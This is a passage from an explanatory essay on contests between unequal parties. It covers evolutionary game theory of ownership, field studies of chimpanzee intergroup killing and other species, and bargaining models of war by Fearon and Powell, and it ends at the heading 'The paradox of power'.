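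*Punish the thief* (Hinsch and Komdeur, 2017) models owners who differ in how willing they are to defend what they have, and thieves who can find out which owners are more willing. Thieves evolve to avoid the owners most likely to attack them. This makes defence more worthwhile for owners, which makes caution more worthwhile for thieves. The feedback can preserve ownership even if defence does little or nothing to stop a theft in progress. A weak owner might therefore protect itself by being known to fight, but only if its attacks hurt the thief enough to be worth avoiding.

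### Uncertain strength and bluff

Animals may not know which of them is stronger, or they may know which is stronger but not which would win. Maynard Smith and Parker show that these two kinds of uncertainty have different effects.

Doubt about who would win protects the weak, because when size is a poor guide to the outcome, x is close to 0.5 and the threshold is low. Doubt about who is stronger, however, leads to fights, because each animal may believe that the other is smaller. Maynard Smith and Parker analyse a population that is half large and half small. Each animal judges whether its opponent is larger, smaller or the same size, and is right two-thirds of the time. If large animals always win, the stable rule for any D/V between about 0.2 and 18 is to escalate against opponents that seem smaller and display against those that seem larger. Above 18, injury is so harmful that it is unwise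 always to attack an opponent that seems smaller, since that judgement may be wrong.

No rule by which the weaker wins is stable in that case. If large animals win only two-thirds of their fights, such a rule is stable when D/V is between 2.3 and 18. With perfect information the threshold at those odds would be 2, so in this example misjudgement mainly causes some injuries and makes little difference to how much inequality the rule can bear.

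Opponents can also learn about each other during a fight. In another of the paper's examples, two animals fight in rounds, like rams butting heads. The prize is worth 10, and the penalty for losing a round is 1 in the first round, 2 in the second, then 4, 8 and 16. The animals know how large the difference in strength is, but not which of them is stronger. If the stronger wins at least 95 per cent of rounds, an animal that loses the first round leaves at once. If it wins 85 or 90 per cent, a loser leaves after the second round, and if it wins 70 to 80 per cent, after the third. When the two are equal, 72 per cent of animals are prepared to go on for four rounds. Animals lose the most in fights between near equals, and when the difference is large, they find out almost immediately which is stronger.

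If appearances settle contests, an animal can gain by looking stronger than it is. A mane or a crest may increase its apparent size with fewer resources than real growth would take. Maynard Smith and Parker find that this kind of bluff will spread if opponents can't detect it. It works best for an animal that looks big but behaves according to its real size, because its opponent backs down whenever it is willing to fight. An owner could keep its territory this way however weak it was.

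Bluff also gives an advantage to an animal that can detect it, because that animal wins contests against opponents that only look as strong as it is. But it also gets into fights with opponents of its own real size, which would have backed down if both had gone by appearances. If the two situations are equally common, the ability to detect bluff spreads when D/V is less than 2. Bluff can therefore last where fights are very dangerous, because detecting it brings too little gain. It would lose this protection if a stronger side found an easy way to measure its opponent's real strength without risking a fight.

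### Animals with nothing to lose

In the worked case above, the weak owner gives way because it has more to lose by fighting. Maynard Smith and Parker treat V and D as fixed and assume that any animal may find itself in either position. The threshold does not depend on animals changing places, since it is calculated separately for the stronger and weaker animals. But if some animals are always on the losing side, they may no longer have reason to give way.

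Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, argues that D depends on the prospects of animals that retreat. D is the number of offspring an animal can expect if it retreats minus the number it can expect if it fights and loses. Grafen considers a species in which territories last a long time, only animals with a territory can breed, and vacant territories are rare. If everyone respects ownership, an animal without a territory will probably never breed. It therefore loses almost nothing by dying in a fight, and D is close to zero. V, the value of winning, is high because others will then respect the winner's ownership for a long time. The rule of respect thus raises V and lowers D until D is no longer greater than V, when the rule stops being stable. Grafen calls this the desperado effect.

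Suppose an owner can expect 5 offspring and an animal that keeps retreating can expect 0.1. For the retreating animal, V (what it gains by winning) is 4.9 and D (what it loses by being defeated) is at most 0.1, so it does better to fight even with a 3 per cent chance of winning. Owners then have to fight intruders off, because showing an intruder that it would very probably lose will not make it leave.

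The argument applies to any difference that creates permanent losers, which Grafen calls a divisive asymmetry. Adult size is one, because the smallest animal would lose every contest for the rest of its life. Age is not, because a young animal that gives way to its elders will one day be old itself, so it has a future to protect. The rule "the stronger takes" can therefore also break down. If it leaves weak animals with almost no prospect of breeding, they will fight even when they are very unlikely to win. But if they have no chance at all of winning, they gain nothing by fighting.

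Leimar and McNamara (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Game theory in biology*, a review of fifty years of research. They argue that whether animals fight dangerously depends more on how much they could still gain after losing than on any threat of retaliation. When the loser has no future, the weaker animal has no reason to withdraw, and the theory predicts fights to the death. Weak parties will thus tend to yield if they can accept the result, and otherwise fight.

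Large differences in wealth may undermine restraint even between equally strong animals. Hare, Reeve and Blossey (2016), in *Evolutionary routes to stable ownership*, model animals with equal fighting ability but different holdings. A strategy of respecting what others have and retaliating against those who don't is stable when the holdings are not too unequal, but not when one side has many times as much as the other.

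### Whether owners are respected or merely strong

If owners are usually stronger than intruders, intruders may leave because they would lose a fight, and ownership itself may matter little. Grafen suspects that this explains much apparent respect. An animal looking for a territory might approach many owners to check whether a place is occupied or how strong its owner is, then seriously fight only the weakest. An observer would record many retreats and one fight. Grafen therefore distinguishes respect for ownership from respect for owners.

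By 2006, most biologists had come to doubt that pure convention explained much of animals' respect for ownership, because studies usually found that owners were stronger than intruders or had more to gain. However, Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006) argued in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* that respect can evolve without any difference in strength, and that finding such a difference does not prove that it caused the respect.

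Like Grafen, they let the value of a territory and the prospects of animals without one, called floaters, depend on how the whole population behaves. Floaters come across occupied territories and decide whether to challenge the owner. Some fights kill the loser. When an owner dies of other causes, the nearest floater takes its place. If floaters fight often, many die, so the survivors have fewer rivals for the next vacancy and waiting becomes a better choice. Owners have no similar reason to become less aggressive, because fewer floaters means fewer challenges, which makes a territory more valuable and so more worth defending.

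Kokko and colleagues ran the model 1,000 times with randomly chosen death rates, risks of fighting and encounter rates, starting each time from a population in which everyone fought. Full or partial respect for owners evolved in 592 runs, and everyone went on fighting in 398. The paradoxical rule, under which owners give way to intruders, evolved in only 10 runs, in which owners died on average 44 times as fast as floaters. Fighting persisted under the conditions Grafen had described, where floaters died young and owners seldom left a vacancy.

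The researchers then made half of all animals strong at birth and let the strong always beat the weak. In one example, the share of encounters in which floaters challenged owners fell from about 40 per cent to 23 per cent. Strong animals had come to make up 94 per cent of owners but only 48 per cent of floaters, so challenging an owner was less worthwhile than before. In this model, inequality slightly strengthened the rule of respect.

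This is consistent with Maynard Smith and Parker's threshold, because the animals in the two models have different information. Floaters in Kokko and colleagues' model know only that they are floaters, not how strong they are or how strong a particular owner is. They treat ownership as a sign of probable strength, so weak owners benefit from the strength of other owners. A strong intruder that could recognise a weak owner would have no reason to rely on the average strength of owners.

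Researchers still disagree about how much ownership itself matters. *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited* (Mesterton-Gibbons and colleagues, 2014) finds that respect for owners evolves more easily if intruders sometimes mistake themselves for owners, but that this does not fully explain why the opposite rule is so rare. According to *Convention and the Origins of Ownership* (2022), models in which animals can change whom they interact with tend to produce rules against ownership. Ownership becomes common in these models when the stakes are high, but it is then less of a convention. Leimar and McNamara think that owners win mainly because they are stronger or more motivated. Parker accepts the proof that an arbitrary convention can settle a Hawk–Dove contest, but thinks, from his experience as a naturalist, that this is unlikely to happen.

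If Leimar and McNamara are right, the many species in which owners usually win provide little evidence that rules of respect protect the weak, because most of the owners that intruders leave alone could have defended themselves anyway. Better evidence would come from contests in which the intruder can see that the owner is the weaker animal.

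## What animals do when one side is much stronger

The best-known evidence that animals respect ownership for its own sake came from a butterfly species, but later studies have cast doubt on it. Experiments on baboons come closer to testing whether a strong animal will respect a weak owner. Groups of chimpanzees sometimes kill neighbours they greatly outnumber.

### Speckled wood butterflies

Male speckled wood butterflies defend patches of sunlight on the woodland floor, where they wait for females. Nicholas Davies studied them in a wood near Oxford for *Territorial defence in the speckled wood butterfly* (1978). When an intruder flew into an occupied patch, the two males spiralled upward together for a few seconds, and then the intruder always left. Davies netted some residents, let other males settle in their patches, and released the original owners. The new residents won. When two males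 settled in one patch without noticing each other, so that both behaved as owners, their spiral flights lasted about ten times as long as usual.

The same male won as a resident and lost as an intruder, which looked like a pure convention, but the swap may also have changed the males' body temperature. A resident warms up by basking in the sun, while a male in a net may cool down. Stutt and Willmer (1998), in *Territorial defence in speckled wood butterflies*, found that warmer males tended to win. Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, doubted that heat was the reason and argued that naturally aggressive males accumulate as residents. After reviewing many such studies, Kokko and colleagues concluded that the evidence on whether owners need an advantage in strength is still inconclusive, because experiments often can't separate an animal's willingness to fight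 from the result of the contest.

Even if Davies was right, we can learn little from his butterflies about large differences in power. They have no weapons, so the loser of a contest loses mainly time and energy, and a weak owner has almost no way to harm an intruder that takes its patch. An intruder also has little reason to insist on a takeover, because the loser can look for another patch or search for females in the treetops.

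### Hamadryas baboons

Male hamadryas baboons have long canine teeth and can hurt each other badly. Several males live in the same troop, and each keeps his own females close. In *Triadic differentiation* (1974), Hans Kummer and two colleagues tested whether other males respect these bonds. They put a male in an enclosure with a female he did not know, while a second male from the same troop watched from a cage. When they let the second male in, he generally did not try to take the female, and often avoided even looking at the pair. When the researchers later reversed the roles with a different female, the former owner held back. Strength alone can't explain both results, since the same male was stronger each time.

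The restraint was less reliable when the rival far outranked the owner, as the theory of unequal contests predicts. Bachmann and Kummer (1980), in *Male assessment of female choice in hamadryas baboons*, measured how much each female liked her owner and found that rivals were also more likely to challenge him when she liked him less. A male who takes an unwilling female may have trouble keeping her, so she is worth less to him. If so, a weak owner's protection comes partly from the female's ability to leave rather than from his own strength.

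These experiments are better evidence for a convention than the butterfly study, because a dominant male sometimes held back from taking something he could probably have won. But the owner could still wound him, and the two would normally go on living in the same troop. The result therefore applies to moderate differences in rank between males who can injure each other. It doesn't show how a male would treat an owner who couldn't hurt him.

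### Killing between chimpanzee communities

Chimpanzee communities defend territories, but their members travel in small parties that change through the day, so a large party may come across a lone member of a neighbouring community. The primatologist Richard Wrangham based his imbalance-of-power hypothesis on this fact in *Evolution of Coalitionary Killing* (1999). It holds that animals will kill members of neighbouring groups if the groups are hostile and one party is sometimes so much stronger than another that it can attack with almost no risk. Natural selection then favours a tendency to look for such chances, because each killing weakens a rival group.

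The hypothesis implies that chimpanzees pay attention to numbers, and researchers have tested this by playing recorded calls from a loudspeaker. According to *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*, parties approached the call of a single strange male only if they contained at least three adult males. Such experiments, combined with mathematical models, suggest that chimpanzees enter a contest when they outnumber the other side by about 1.5 to one. Real patrols at Taï in Côte d'Ivoire and Ngogo in Uganda also tended to be larger and include more adult males when they approached intruders than when they retreated.

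Actual killings happen at much more lopsided odds. In *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies* (2014), Wilson, Boesch and colleagues compiled records from 18 chimpanzee communities, covering 426 years of observation in total. They counted 152 killings in 15 of the communities: 58 observed, 41 inferred from strong evidence, and 53 suspected. Males made up 92 per cent of the attackers. In the 30 killings between communities with known numbers on both sides, attackers outnumbered defenders by a median of eight to one. The median attacking party had nine males, while the median party under attack had one female and no males.

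These figures cover only encounters that ended in a death. They don't show how often a party with an eight-to-one advantage leaves its neighbours alone, so we can't use them to estimate how likely a strong side is to attack. Together with the playback experiments, though, they make it likely that relative numbers affect the decision to attack.

When eight chimpanzees attack one, they are almost certain to win, and the victim can barely hurt them because some can hold it down while others bite and hit. The victim's companions could retaliate later by catching one of the attackers alone. But a chimpanzee community, unlike a battalion in the trenches, can't quickly replace its dead, because raising a new adult male takes well over a decade. Each killing therefore reduces the community's ability to retaliate, and a series of killings can turn a rival community's small advantage into a large one.

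Chimpanzees don't kill simply because they have an advantage in numbers. They could gang up on a member of their own community almost any day, whereas those at Kanyawara in Uganda met outsiders on only about 2 per cent of the days researchers followed them. Yet 62 of the 99 victims whose deaths Wilson and colleagues classed as observed or inferred came from other communities. Males need the other males of their community to defend the territory, which may be one reason they usually spare them. Relatedness may be another. Attackers who took infants from their mothers also sometimes left the mother alive when they seemed able to kill her.

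### Whether people caused the violence

Some anthropologists have argued that chimpanzees kill each other because people have disturbed them by cutting down forest, hunting, spreading disease or handing out food. If so, crowding and stress would explain the killings better than unequal strength would.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by comparing communities. They used three measures of human influence: whether people had regularly fed the chimpanzees, the size of the protected area, and a disturbance rating from the directors of each research site. They compared these with the number of adult males, the population density, and whether the chimpanzees belonged to the eastern or western population. A statistical model using only the number of males and the density had 6.8 times as much support as one using the three measures of human influence. Ngogo, where people had never fed the chimpanzees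 and caused little disturbance, had the highest rate of killing. Bossou in Guinea, the site that people had altered most, had no killings. The rate did not rise over time once the researchers allowed for the growing number of communities under study.

The result depends partly on which data are included. When the researchers left out Ngogo, only density still had a clear effect, and when they added the suspected killings, only the number of males did. Human influence had no clear effect in any version of the analysis. One objection, made in an essay published by ProSocial World, is that every population has its own history of habitat loss, crop raiding and poaching, and that chimpanzees adapt their behaviour to it. A single rating per site could miss such differences. But even if human disturbance makes chimpanzees more violent in some places, it does not explain why the attackers so heavily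 outnumber their victims.

### What the killers gain

Killing neighbours can bring chimpanzees large benefits, according to a study of the Ngogo community (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025, *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*). Between 1998 and 2008, the Ngogo chimpanzees killed 21 members of neighbouring groups, 13 of them in an area to the north-east. In 2009 they moved into that area, which enlarged their territory by 22 per cent. The study compared the three years before the expansion with the three years after. Births rose from 15 to 37, and an infant's chance of dying before the age of three fell from 41 to 8 per cent. Males did most of the killing, and they benefited too, because males of the community had fathered all the infants.

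This evidence compares one community before and after one event, so something else could have caused part of the change. The researchers checked the most obvious alternative, that more trees were in fruit, and found that the share had not risen. The estimates are also imprecise. The risk of infant death was 5.7 times as high before the expansion as after it, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 21.5. More food probably helped the infants, and the loss of neighbours who would otherwise have killed some of them may have helped too.

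The Ngogo chimpanzees were better off with their neighbours dead than alive, because the neighbours occupied land with food on it and offered nothing in return. A stronger side in that position gains by removing the weaker one, not just by taking a larger share.

### The split at Ngogo

The Ngogo chimpanzee community grew to about 200 members, the largest scientists have recorded, and then broke apart. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the split. For the first twenty years of the study, the chimpanzees moved freely between two clusters, the Western and the Central. According to ScienceBlog's *Chimpanzee Civil War Rewrites What We Know About Violence* (2026), 44 per cent of the infants born between 2004 and 2014 had parents from different clusters. Five adult males and one adult female died in 2014, and some of the males may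 have linked the two clusters. The clusters began to avoid each other in 2015, the same year a new male became the highest-ranking. An epidemic in 2017 killed 25 more chimpanzees, and by 2018 the clusters had become two groups with separate territories.

The Western group then began killing its former companions. UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026) reports attacks on seven adult males and 17 infants between 2018 and 2024. Another 14 adolescent and adult males from the Central group disappeared between 2021 and 2024, though they had not looked ill. The Western group apparently lost no members, and it eventually overtook the Central group in numbers and territory, according to Prothom Alo's *Scientists stunned as chimpanzees turn on friends in killing spree*.

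The Western group, which attacked, had started as the smaller one. UT Austin gives 83 Western members and 107 Central members at the time of the split. *Turn-taking in grooming interactions of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes schweinfurthii) in the wild* gives about 84 and 116, and its observers watched 15 Western males and 27 Central ones. The researchers suggest that the Western males won because they had close, long-standing bonds. This is compatible with Wrangham's hypothesis, which concerns the numbers present at an attack, because a smaller group that stays together can outnumber its victims if the larger group is scattered.

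The two clusters had lived in peace for two decades, and neither became much stronger before the peace ended. Their social ties broke down first, and the Western group then used whatever local advantages it could find. Until the split, males from both clusters had patrolled the borders together, so each cluster was of some use to the other. Afterwards they competed for the same forest. A large imbalance may have made the killings safe for the attackers, but the loss of these ties seems to be why the Western group attacked its former companions.

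### Concessions to subordinates

In many species that breed in groups, a dominant animal could drive out or attack a weaker one but lets it stay and sometimes breed. In *A model for the evolution of despotic versus egalitarian societies* (1983), the biologist Sandra Vehrencamp explained this by the dominant's need for help. Biologists call the uneven division of breeding in a group reproductive skew. Theories like hers treat the weaker animal's share of the breeding as a concession that keeps it from leaving.

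Suppose a dominant female can raise 4 young alone, or 6 with the help of an unrelated subordinate who could raise 1 by herself elsewhere. The subordinate will stay if at least 1 of the 6 is hers, which leaves the dominant with up to 5 instead of 4. The subordinate's help adds 2 young, but she may get only 1 of them, because her share depends on how many she could raise if she left. If she has nowhere else to breed, she may get none.

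Relatives may also stay for a smaller share of the breeding. Full sisters share half their genes, so biologists count each of a sister's young as worth half of one of a female's own. Suppose a subordinate would have 1 young if she left, and her dominant sister would then have 4. Leaving would be worth 1 + 4/2 = 3 to her. If she stayed and had none, her sister would have 6, which would also be worth 3, so she has no reason to leave even if she never breeds. In later versions of the theory, subordinates who could otherwise fight for control of the group get an additional share, so the ability to do harm can also improve their terms.

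The evidence that dominant animals deliberately let subordinates breed is weak. Tim Clutton-Brock (1998), in *Reproductive skew, concessions and limited control*, pointed out that subordinates may breed because dominants can't stop them. Dominant female meerkats, for example, often temporarily evict pregnant subordinates, which is hard to see as granting them a share of the breeding. Nonacs and Hager (2011), in *The past, present and future of reproductive skew theory and experiments*, reviewed studies of many species and found that the patterns predicted by the models were fairly rare. Being useful probably often keeps a weak animal in the group, but it is less clear that it earns the animal a share of the breeding.

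### Bonobos

Bonobos are as closely related to people as chimpanzees are, and they also live in communities with several males and females. Neighbouring communities often meet, groom each other and share food. In 92 years of observation across four communities, Wilson and colleagues found one suspected killing.

The first documented death of an infant bonobo after an attack by another community occurred in August 2024, at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of Congo. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) describes how four females and a male from one community chased and attacked Rose, a female from another, when the communities met at a fruiting vine. Fifteen minutes later, a young female from the attackers' community was carrying Rose's 52-day-old daughter. The young female's mother then took the infant and carried it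 until it died the next day. She held its head to her nipples, but may have had no milk. The body had no injuries that pointed to a lethal attack, and the researchers think the death was a by-product of the fight.

Rose, a bonobo, was outnumbered five to one by attackers from a neighbouring community, but they let her escape. She was feeding again that afternoon, and the two communities nested near each other that evening. Chimpanzees with such an advantage over a neighbour have often killed it, but one incident isn't enough to tell us what bonobos usually do.

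One explanation for the difference, suggested by Wilson and colleagues, is opportunity: bonobos find enough food to travel in larger parties, so they are seldom alone and exposed. Rose's escape suggests that this is not the whole explanation, since her attackers had the opportunity. Bonobos may also be less hostile because they gain more from their neighbours, including food and grooming. Female bonobos can also hold high rank, and males do not coerce them sexually as male chimpanzees do.

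The contrast shows why a finding about one species can't simply be applied to another, even a close relative. It may not even apply to the whole of one species. Eastern chimpanzees killed significantly more often than bonobos, but western chimpanzees' rate was not clearly different from bonobos'. Sandel and colleagues argue that the Ngogo split challenges the view that ethnic or religious differences are the main cause of human wars. The split does show that lethal conflict can arise among chimpanzees without such differences, but people can also make agreements, call on outsiders to enforce them, and buy from a neighbour what they might otherwise take.

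## Bargaining between unequals, and bargaining while the gap grows

Parties that can make agreements can divide what they both want instead of fighting or giving up everything. Bargaining theory predicts the division from what each side would get without an agreement. The economist Jack Hirshleifer wrote in *The Dark Side of the Force* that what a nation can achieve by diplomacy depends largely on what would happen in a war.

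### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash published the standard theory of bargaining in 1950. As Schaller and Skaperdas (2019) explain in *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-Front Investments*, it requires only the set of agreements open to the parties and the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. He proved that no other rule meets four conditions: the agreement wastes nothing, it treats parties in identical positions identically, it doesn't depend on the units used to measure payoffs, and it doesn't change if options the parties would not have chosen are removed.

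Suppose two sides are dividing 100, care only about their average payoff, and would get d₁ and d₂ without an agreement. The first side's share x then maximises (x − d₁)(100 − x − d₂), which gives:

x = 50 + (d₁ − d₂)/2

Each side gets its disagreement payoff, which is what it would get without a deal, plus half of what the agreement adds. If two sides are dividing 100 and both would otherwise get nothing, each gets 50. If the first would otherwise get 40 and the second 20, the agreement adds 40, so the split is 60–40.

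A side can improve its terms by worsening the other side's alternative to a deal, even if its own alternative stays the same. If the first side destroys the second side's alternative, so that the second would get nothing instead of 20 without a deal, the split moves from 60–40 to 70–30. Nash's solution takes the disagreement point as given, however the parties arrived at it.

### Why both sides can do better than war

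The political scientist James Fearon used a similar model in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) to ask why wars happen at all. Suppose that A and B both want a prize worth 100, that the winner of a war would take all of it, and that each side would use up 10 in fighting. If A wins with probability p, A can expect 100p − 10 from war, and B can expect 100(1 − p) − 10. Together they can expect only 80, because fighting uses up 20. Some peaceful division of the 100 must therefore give both of them more than war would.

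| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| A expects from war | 40 | 85 |
| B expects from war | 40 | −5 |
| A's share in the splits that both prefer to war | 40 to 60 | 85 to 100 |
| Nash's solution (A–B) | 50–50 | 95–5 |
| Split if A makes a single final offer | 60–40 | 100–0 |
| Split if B makes a single final offer | 40–60 | 85–15 |

In Fearon's model, inequality alone gives A and B no reason to fight, although B's peace terms get much worse as A grows stronger.

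When p is 0.95, B would rather give up the whole prize than fight for a 5 per cent chance of winning it. B may still get something, because A would give up as much as 15 to avoid a war. Nash's solution gives B 5, but this assumes that war follows if the talks fail. If A knows that B would surrender instead, the disagreement point is 100–0 and B gets nothing. Like a weak animal defending a territory, B benefits from being willing to fight at a loss, as long as A believes it would fight.

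An agreement made between equals can survive some inequality. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls a state dissatisfied if it expects more from fighting than it has now. If A and B split the prize equally, A becomes dissatisfied only when p, its chance of winning a war, rises above 0.6. Until then, B can ignore A's threats, because carrying them out would leave A worse off. If war cost A 40 instead of 10, the equal split would be safe until p reached 0.9. Once A is dissatisfied, B does better by conceding just enough to satisfy A than by fighting, as long as both sides know the facts and power is not shifting.

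Fearon measures the cost of war relative to the value of the prize. A strong side that cares little about the prize therefore has a high cost of war, even if it would suffer few losses.

### Private information

If a better deal than war always exists, something must stop the parties from reaching it. One obstacle is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't. Suppose A believes it would win with probability 0.95, while B believes the two are evenly matched. A then wants at least 85 and B wants at least 40, so no division of 100 will satisfy both.

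The two sides could solve this problem by sharing what they know, but each has reasons to mislead the other. Exaggerating its strength may get a side better terms, and its war plans may fail if it reveals them. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, whereas the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. Fearon argues that it could not use this intelligence to get a better offer, because the Russians would not have believed claims about the quality of Japanese forces, and explaining the plan of attack would have made it less likely to work.

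A strong side may also risk war because it doesn't know how much damage the weaker side can bear, but a very large advantage can remove that risk. Suppose A would win with probability 0.7, and war would do B either 5 or 25 in damage, with equal chances. B will accept a demand for 75 in either case, but will accept a demand for 95 only if the damage would be 25. If A demands 95, half the time it gets 95, and half the time it gets a war worth 60 to it. That averages 77.5, so A prefers the gamble to a certain 75. But if A would win with probability 0.95, it can demand everything and B will surrender, because B gains nothing by fighting at either level of damage.

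Weak parties sometimes fight wars they expect to lose. Fearon suggests that the Finns and the Chechens fought much larger opponents partly to earn a reputation for being hard to subjugate.

Powell thinks private information explains the start of some wars better than their length. After a few years of fighting, each side usually knows what the other can do, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. The explanation also fits poorly with Britain's conduct before the Second World War, since Britain became more willing to fight Germany as it became surer of what Hitler wanted.

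### Prizes that the parties can't divide

Some prizes, such as a throne, seem to allow no compromise. If A and B are evenly matched, whichever side is left without the prize would rather fight, because it can expect 40 from war. If A wins with probability 0.95, B will let A have the prize, so extreme inequality again prevents war.

Fearon doubts that many prizes are really indivisible, because the side that gets the prize can usually compensate the other. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Parties can also draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to allocate construction contracts among their families.

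Powell argues that the real difficulty is commitment. If A and B draw lots with equal chances for a prize worth 100, each can expect 50, which is more than the 40 it could expect from war. But the loser of the draw has nothing and could still expect 40 by fighting, so a lottery works only if both sides can bind themselves to accept the result.

### When one side is becoming stronger

A party has a commitment problem if it can't bind itself now to keep a promise it will later want to break. Fearon and Powell use this idea to explain preventive war, in which a declining side attacks before its rival becomes too strong.

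Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 100 in each of ten periods. They can fight only once. Each loses 10 by fighting, and the winner takes everything from then on. A wins with probability 0.5 if they fight in the first period and 0.95 if they fight later. Both value later periods as much as the present one.

If B attacks at once, it can expect half of 1,000, minus the 10 it loses by fighting, or 490. If it waits, A can give it at most the whole 100 in the first period. After that, B can expect only 0.05 × 900 − 10 = 35 from war, and if A sets the terms, it will leave B no more than that. Waiting therefore brings B at most 135, so it attacks.

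Both sides would do better with a binding agreement to share equally, which would give them 500 each instead of 490. But in the second period, A could expect 0.95 × 900 − 10 = 845 from war, while the agreement would give it only 450. A would want to renegotiate, and B knows this in advance. Even if B could set the terms, it would have to leave A 845 of the remaining 900. Waiting would then bring B at most 155, far less than 490.

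B, the declining side, attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept", in Fearon's words, not because it expects A to attack later. This can happen even if neither side is mistaken about the other or wants war for its own sake. A might sincerely wish to bind itself, since that would save it from being attacked.

A slower shift in power can avoid war. Suppose A's chance of winning rises by 0.05 each period, reaching 0.95 in the tenth. A can keep the peace by giving B 95 in the first period, 85 in the second and steadily less after that, with 10 in the ninth and nothing in the last. B gets 490 in total, as much as it could expect from an immediate war, and A gets 510. B would never gain by fighting. Power ends up as unequal as in the first example, but B loses its share gradually and without a war.

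Powell gives a general condition for war. Let M be what a side can expect from fighting, and let V be the total value of the present and future prizes. If A is the rising side, bargaining breaks down when:

δM_A(next period) − M_A(now) > V − [M_A(now) + M_B(now)]

The left side is the growth in what A can secure by force, with the next period discounted by δ. The right side is what the parties save by not fighting, which is 20 in this example. With the sudden shift, A's expected payoff from war rises by 355, from 490 to 845. With the gradual shift, it falls from 490 to 485, because A's better chance of winning applies to fewer remaining periods.

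Patience can make preventive war more likely. In Fearon's version, there are infinitely many periods and the prize is worth 1 in each. The declining side attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where δ is the discount factor (higher means more patient), p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, and c is the declining side's cost of war. As δ approaches 1, the right side approaches zero, so a very patient party will attack to prevent even a small decline. Patience has the opposite effect in an ordinary repeated game, where attacking brings a quick gain and then years of retaliation, because in Fearon's version a single war settles the future for good. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, likewise report that longer time horizons can lead to conflict instead of settlement.

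This result arises partly because Fearon treats the damage from war as a one-time loss, which becomes trivial compared with an endless series of prizes. Powell instead assumes that war destroys a fixed fraction of all future benefits, so the loss remains significant even for very patient parties. If war destroys a tenth of those benefits, the parties fight when the chance of winning shifts by more than about 11 percentage points. If it destroys three-tenths, the threshold rises to about 43 points.

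In 1914, fear of decline influenced German leaders, who expected Russia to become much stronger. Russia might have liked to promise not to press its advantage in the Balkans, but nobody could have relied on such a promise. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war but was not enough to cause the war by itself. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies his analysis to states trying to build superintelligent AI and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

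A rising side can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength. European states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make gains too, a practice diplomats called compensation. But this works only if the rising side can hand over or limit the source of its strength, which is easier with a province than with superior skill.

Concessions can shift power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands near Leningrad, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to demand more. In a model described by Powell, Fearon found that this problem does not lead to war if each small concession changes the balance only slightly. The weaker side keeps giving way because fighting is never better than making the next concession. War becomes possible when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, greatly changes the chance of winning.

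A first-strike advantage can also ruin an agreement, even between equals. If whichever side attacks first wins with probability 0.65, each can expect 55 from a surprise attack, and no division of 100 gives both that much. Fearon points out that repeated dealings don't help if the first attack may eliminate the victim, because an eliminated victim can't retaliate.

### Whether inequality alone can cause war

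Schaller and Skaperdas challenge the conclusion that inequality alone doesn't cause conflict. In their model, the parties spend money on preparations, such as weapons or lawyers, before they either bargain or fight. Preparing for a fight improves a side's bargaining position, so both sides prepare even if they expect to settle. When one side is much stronger, the two spend less in total if they expect to fight than if they expect to bargain. The stronger side can also expect a larger share from fighting than Nash's solution would give it. It may therefore prefer to commit to a fight from the start.

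This requires a way to make the commitment binding, because both sides would gain by settling once the preparations are complete. The experimental evidence that Schaller and Skaperdas cite is mixed, and none of it tests their mechanism directly. One laboratory study found that greater inequality did not increase conflict, another found a smaller increase than theory predicted, and a third found an increase only when people had to negotiate the division themselves. Schaller and Skaperdas also observe that the United States has fought only much weaker opponents since it invaded Grenada in 1983. But it has remained at peace with many other weak countries, so its record doesn't show that weakness alone leads to attack.

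Powell argues that a strong side may also fight because keeping the peace is expensive. Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.95 and in peace gets 95 out of 100 in each of ten periods, but has to spend 5 a period on guarding against B. Peace is worth 900 to A, while a war costing 10 is worth 940. A gains by removing B, because it would still need guards if it got a larger share of the prize. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war.

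### When fighting costs the stronger side almost nothing

In Fearon's model, the most B can get without provoking A is 100(1 − p) plus A's cost of war. This maximum rises with B's chance of winning and with B's ability to raise A's cost of war.

| A's chance of winning | War's cost to A | The most B can get |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 15 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
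| 1 | 30 | 30 |

B can't count on getting even this much. Its guaranteed share is what it could expect from fighting, or zero if fighting would leave it worse off than surrender. With a war cost of 10, B's guaranteed share is zero in every row of the table. If B's war cost were zero, its guaranteed share would be 100(1 − p), which also falls to zero as A's victory becomes certain. The last row shows that a side with no hope of winning may still get good terms if its opponent's war cost is high, but that cost alone doesn't guarantee it any share.

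Peace remains possible in the limiting case, but A saves almost nothing by keeping it. A small expense for guards, or a slight wish to have the whole prize, could then make A attack. Even a peaceful settlement could destroy B if the prize included the land or food B needed to survive. The model assumes that the prize is worth the same whether or not B exists. If B's work helps produce the prize, A may gain by leaving B enough to keep working.

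### The paradox of power

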